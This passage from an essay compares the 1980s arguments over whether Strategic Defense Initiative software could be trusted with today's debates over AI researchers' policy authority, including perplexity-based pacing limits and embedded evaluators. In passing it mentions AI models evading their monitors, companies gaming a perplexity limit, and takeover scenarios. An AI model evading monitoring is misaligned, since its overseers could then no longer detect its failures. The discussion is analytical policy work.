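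Frederick Brooks, whose essay supplied Slayton's idea of arbitrary complexity, also disagreed with Parnas. In Senate testimony that OTA quotes, he said he saw no reason why engineers could not build SDI's software with the technology they already had. Parnas had written that he could not do it even with all the resources he wanted. But Brooks was talking about building the software, while Parnas's main conclusion was that nobody could be confident it would work. The two men held similar views on proving software correct. Brooks wrote that the hardest part of the work is arriving at a complete and consistent specification.

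Parnas thought money was distorting his colleagues' judgment. He charged that all the panel's members stood to profit from the continuation of SDI, and that none of them had built battle-management software. Some people had told him they knew the system was impossible but wanted the program to continue because it might fund good research. The Eastport Study Group's recommendations lend some support to the charge about profit. The group advised SDIO to hire contractors as technical managers so that the office could draw on leading researchers like those on the panel. The members' stake in the program is a good reason to scrutinize the group's optimism, but its argument about architecture has to be judged separately.

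### The Office of Technology Assessment's verdict

In its appropriations for fiscal year 1986, Congress ordered its own study, by OTA, of whether SDI was feasible, and the conferees asked specifically about software in their accompanying report. OTA's advisory panel included Parnas and Seitz, as well as Richard Garwin, the physicist who had once seen no reason to spend time on software. Another member was Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for developing Safeguard's software.

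In 1988 OTA concluded that there was a "significant probability", by which it meant one large enough to take seriously, that the defense would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. It defined a catastrophic failure as a drop of at least 90 percent in performance, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary. For example, a system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would have failed catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000.

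OTA based this judgment largely on experience with other systems. The United States had developed software only for terminal defenses, and adding boost-phase and midcourse interception would probably make SDI's software more complex than any in existence. Large systems had become dependable through long use, which SDI could not have before a war. Software engineering was also improving too slowly to change this in the foreseeable future.

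OTA also explained why it had to base its "significant probability" on informed opinion rather than calculation. Engineers often estimate a machine's reliability from the average time between failures of its components, assuming that these fail randomly and independently. But software fails when a particular input reaches an error in the code, and one failure often sets off others. OTA found no single adequate measure of a program's dependability.

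SDIO replied that it could test the software adequately, and that the military had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship-defense system without complete system tests. Minuteman is a poor precedent by the Eastport Study Group's own reasoning, because the missiles can operate separately. Aegis is closer, since it coordinates a defense in real time, but OTA judged it too different from a full missile defense to serve as a model.

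The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported SDI, objected more pointedly in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) that critics, including OTA, had assumed a centralized program and had not evaluated any actual design. Its main example of an alternative was Brilliant Pebbles, a proposal for thousands of small interceptor satellites that would operate almost autonomously. OTA did lack a finished design to examine, which limits how confident anyone could be in its conclusion. But it had considered the effects of reducing coordination, and Brilliant Pebbles would still have needed software that could cope with an unfamiliar attack.

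The Heritage Foundation also said, with some justification, that the press had misread OTA. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the defense "likely" would fail, a stronger claim than OTA had made. But the foundation then understated OTA's claim by treating "significant probability" as a statistician's term. OTA had explained the phrase in ordinary words and had done no statistical test.

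### A hearing without agreement

Parnas was not the only critic. Computer scientists worried about nuclear war had founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in 1981, and its early members studied military planning documents and published technical criticisms of the armed forces' plans for using computers in battle. Scientists also organized a nationwide boycott of SDI research money. In *Discursive Choices*, Slayton describes the boycott as a movement that crossed the boundary between science and politics.

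McCarthy thought the critics had crossed it improperly. In a second draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), he wrote that there might be a controversy among computer scientists but that it was "not about computer science". He feared that his colleagues were exaggerating the relevance of their knowledge to oppose SDI. If he was right, they deserved a hearing as citizens but not as experts. He was treating computer science as a set of general principles, and Parnas had cited no principle that ruled out SDI. But Parnas relied mostly on what happens when people build large programs, which is hard to exclude from the expertise of a field called software engineering.

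The exchange fits Slayton's finding in *Speaking as scientists* that computing professionals never reached the closure that physicists did. Rahul Kanakia of the Stanford News Service reported a stronger claim from her talk, that mathematical models had made computer experts more authoritative. The exchange fits that claim less well. Parnas used some mathematics to explain why software is hard to test, but his essays contain no model that predicts how SDI would fail. To explain why readers should believe him, he cited more than 20 years of research and his work on military aircraft.

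Computer scientists had gained standing since 1969. SDIO paid them for advice before it had settled on a design, a Senate subcommittee heard them debate one another, and Congress asked for a separate analysis of software. Slayton's claim about their authority is convincing if it means that officials now had to listen to the argument about software. But computer scientists lacked the further authority that agreement would have given them, and SDIO could always find an eminent one who thought the problem manageable.

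### Missile defense after 1988

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI toward limited and accidental attacks. Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, noted that most American students did not know the substance of the arguments over SDI's software, although new plans for a national defense had made them relevant again. In 2004 the United States began placing interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far more ambitious system, later named Golden Dome, which revived the idea of interceptors in orbit. A few weeks later the American Physical Society published a study of missile defense that dealt mainly with physical obstacles, such as the few minutes available for hitting a rising missile and the difficulty of telling warheads from decoys.

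## What AI researchers claim in policy, compared with these cases

Both Slayton and Parnas later applied their arguments to artificial intelligence. In 2018 the US Defense Department published an AI strategy that called for "calculated risk taking". Slayton (2020), in *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the risks of AI "cannot be reliably calculated", because they emerge from the arbitrary complexity of information systems. Designers build in a model of the data a machine will receive, and also a model of how people will work with the machine. Either model can be wrong by accident, and an adversary can exploit either on purpose. That gives her four kinds of risk, and she has an example of each:

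| | Wrong by accident | Exploited on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| How the machine handles data | The Patriot at Dhahran ran for days with a clock meant for short runs | In the Vietnam War, empty trucks or animals could fool the sensors that American aircraft dropped in the jungle |
| How people work with the machine | Drone operators mistook armed men on their way to a wedding for attackers | Social media bots manipulate users who like and follow out of habit |

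Most of these examples predate modern machine learning or don't depend on it, so they support her claim only by analogy. Her remedy is to keep updating the models and train people to question them, a task she doesn't limit to AI researchers.

Parnas (1988) had already called many AI techniques "cut and try". In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2017) objected at length that AI programs rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that are supported by experience but not by theory. He argued that people can use such rules safely because they usually notice when a rule recommends something stupid, but a computer follows it anyway. He recalled examining a 1967 doctoral thesis about a program that supposedly understood drawings and text. He made the program fail repeatedly, and the student's supervisor, Herbert Simon, answered that it "was not designed for antagonistic users". An enemy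 choosing decoys would likewise be trying to make a missile defense program fail.

Parnas classed machine learning as a heuristic method and wrote that neural networks could perform simple tasks. His description of neural networks is now out of date, since those behind today's AI models can write code and solve science problems. He also demanded that developers document where a program works and where it fails, and that demand still applies.

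One reader suggested that computer scientists develop an equation to estimate AI's risks. In his reply, printed in *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, Parnas said that no formula could reliably predict the risk of something nobody had properly defined. He and Slayton agree that the risk cannot be calculated, but they disagree about how to respond. Parnas wants programs that engineers can show to be correct, while Slayton expects any model to need revision as the world changes.

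### The claim to a leading voice

Many AI researchers believe their expertise entitles them to a leading voice in policy. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues come close to saying this in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). They argue that AI researchers must take part in every stage of regulating weapons that use modern AI to select targets or advise on lethal force. They reason that such weapons fail in ways that depend on the model's technical behavior. For example, a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and its operators may not notice. They describe researchers as those "best equipped to evaluate system behavior".

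This is a modest claim to standing, but it becomes a claim to lead if officials also let researchers decide which risks matter and how much risk is acceptable. The paper also defends AI researchers' own interests when it warns that governments may restrict their publications and travel.

Slayton offers no test for AI researchers' policy claims, but her missile defense cases suggest four things to compare: whether the field has codified its knowledge of the failures in question, whether its researchers hold positions where decisions are made, whether they agree with one another, and whether they are independent of those who profit. The list is an inference from her history, not her own.

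### Codified knowledge and the perplexity dispute

AI researchers can measure capability in some detail. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when leading companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But a capability score does not show how a system will fail. A dispute that began in November 2026 shows how large the gap still is between measuring what a system can do and knowing how it will fail.

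Companies train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it tries to solve problems and receives rewards for success. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>N</sub>, then

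loss = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N

and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>.

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted AI companies to commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in a post a week later. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would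 happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity shares some strengths with the physicists' radar equations. Anyone with access to the model and a sample of text can compute it, and the result does not depend on their politics. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, grants that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

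Loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported these figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
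| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Companies would also find it hard to share a limit, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, and its perplexity is infinite because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

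Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of unintended behavior may be greater. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the overall trend, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

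Pachocki had already said that ignoring later training was a weakness of his proposal, and Larsen and colleagues still favor adopting the proposal as a start. So the participants mostly agree about what perplexity measures. But none of them can calculate from perplexity how likely a model is to evade its monitors, even though OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Kaplan would test evasion directly, and would also track capability after training and how much AI speeds up AI research.

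Researchers have begun to study the failures themselves. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It says that qualitative arguments "currently dominate" this discussion. AI researchers are therefore better equipped than the computer specialists of 1969, but on dangerous failures they still argue largely from cases and judgment, as Parnas did. Kaplan's last objection implies that if policy limits only what experts can measure, the danger may grow in the part they can't, a warning that would also have been useful to Slayton's physicists.

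### Seats inside the companies

AI researchers now have access to systems before the public does. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

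These evaluators can examine real systems, whereas Parnas could judge only plans. But Parnas advised the government office that was buying the system, while the evaluators work inside the companies that make the systems they evaluate, on terms those companies have accepted. A delay in publication could also matter a good deal if the company uses the model in the meantime.

A position at a company is no substitute for one in government. Congress does hear from AI researchers such as Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, who has testified to the Senate about misaligned AI. But since 1995 Congress has had no Office of Technology Assessment to evaluate such testimony. Researchers have fewer positions in military policy, where Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that defense officials led the early efforts at regulation with little scientific input.

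### Agreement within the field

Computer scientists never agreed about SDI, and AI researchers are at least as divided about AI's most serious risks. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compared AI to electricity and expected its effects to unfold over decades. Models have improved very quickly since then, but that doesn't settle the matter, because much of their argument is about how slowly institutions adopt technology that already works.

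The first *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recorded the same split in January 2025. Some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Parnas also dissented, saying in his published reply that he did not share the fear that AI would make people superfluous, although he considered AI programs untrustworthy.

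Pachocki, Kaplan and Larsen's group disagree about much less. They all want to pace the development of the most capable models and accept that perplexity misses some of the progress. But an official who doubts that AI is so dangerous won't be persuaded because people who already assume it is agree with each other. That official can find an eminent expert to support the doubt, as SDIO could in 1985. AI researchers can speak with more authority about why a given test is inadequate than about the probability of a takeover.

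### Independence

Parnas charged that members of the SDI panel stood to profit from the program. In AI this conflict of interest is harder to avoid, because many of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, and often own shares in those companies. Pachocki and Kaplan are both chief scientists, and Kaplan co-founded the company whose internal index he used to criticize a rival's proposal.

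Self-interest does not explain everything the companies have done. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would give competitors a clearer view of its position. Constantin reported that OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". In late November, according to Faisal, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. But a company that has slowed down gains commercially if its rivals must slow down too, so its support for shared limits is weaker evidence of motives beyond self-interest than its own slowdown.

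Daniel Kokotajlo is perhaps the closest counterpart to Parnas. He left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. He then helped write *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario with supporting forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. Two of his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, also worked with Alek Westover to write the analysis of perplexity limits.

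Kokotajlo risked more money than Parnas, who gave up a consulting fee and remained a professor. Both men published their reasons, so readers did not have to rely on their sincerity. Parnas gave reasons why nobody could trust a particular kind of program, and other software engineers could check them against existing systems. *AI 2027*, however, depends on projected trends and judgments about what future systems will do. Critics can test its assumptions one at a time, but they can't test the forecast as a whole until they see what happens.

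### The safety engineers' rival claim

Some critics deny that AI researchers have the right disciplinary repertoire. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that safety engineering, which developed around nuclear power and weapons, already has the methods that AI needs. They take the field's principles from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal analysis of nuclear risk.

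In this tradition, engineers examine how a system could cause harm in a particular use, estimate how often that would happen, and compare the estimate with a limit society has accepted. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers also use graded standards for safety functions that act on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. The strictest standard listed by Khlaaf and Myers West allows no more than one failure in 10,000 demands.

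"Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security" accuses AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing terms from safety engineering and changing their meaning. A traditional safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. It has to meet a threshold set outside the argument. The paper objects that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set that threshold. It also criticizes companies for promising that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or saying what probability they would accept.

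Safety engineers lack much of what they would need to apply their methods to AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that current certification procedures, designed for conventional systems, give little guidance on how to measure AI. The Office of Technology Assessment had similar difficulty judging the reliability of SDI's software. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves write that AI fails in ways "distinctly and unpredictably different" from people. A safety engineer can insist on fewer than one failure in 10,000, but may need an AI researcher to explain whether a test result will hold under new conditions.

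That answer supports using both professions, but it does not address the other half of the objection, which is about who decides. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with estimating the risk, and the public's representatives decide how much of it to accept. Knowing how a model was trained gives a researcher no special authority over that choice. OpenAI concedes a similar point when it says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

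### Where the analogy fails

Parnas doubted that a planned system could be trusted to work, while many warnings about AI concern systems that already work and are widely used. So although a successful test of SDI would have weakened Parnas's case, a more capable AI model may strengthen Christiano's, because he fears what capable systems will do. Parnas came somewhat closer to these warnings in his 2017 article. He warned that AI programs that almost always work are dangerous because people learn to depend on them and may be unable to carry on when the programs fail.

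SDI also had only one buyer, so a critic who convinced Congress could have ended the program. AI companies compete, and a warning that persuades one of them may give the others an advantage. OpenAI argues for shared rules for this reason. But Larsen and colleagues point out that under one such rule, a perplexity limit, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and a thief or a company that broke the agreement could then advance very quickly.

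The largest difference is that people can test AI systems in use. Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If each use independently has a 0.0001 chance of failing, the chance of no failures in n uses is 0.9999<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 30,000. A popular chatbot could reach that number very quickly, while SDI would have had no realistic uses before a war.

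The calculation assumes that future use will resemble the trial and that somebody will notice each failure. If a model can evade its monitors, its failures may go unnoticed. The first assumption doesn't hold for weapons, because combat differs from exercises and an enemy adapts. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that governments unsure how AI weapons will perform could even seek out conflicts in which to test them.
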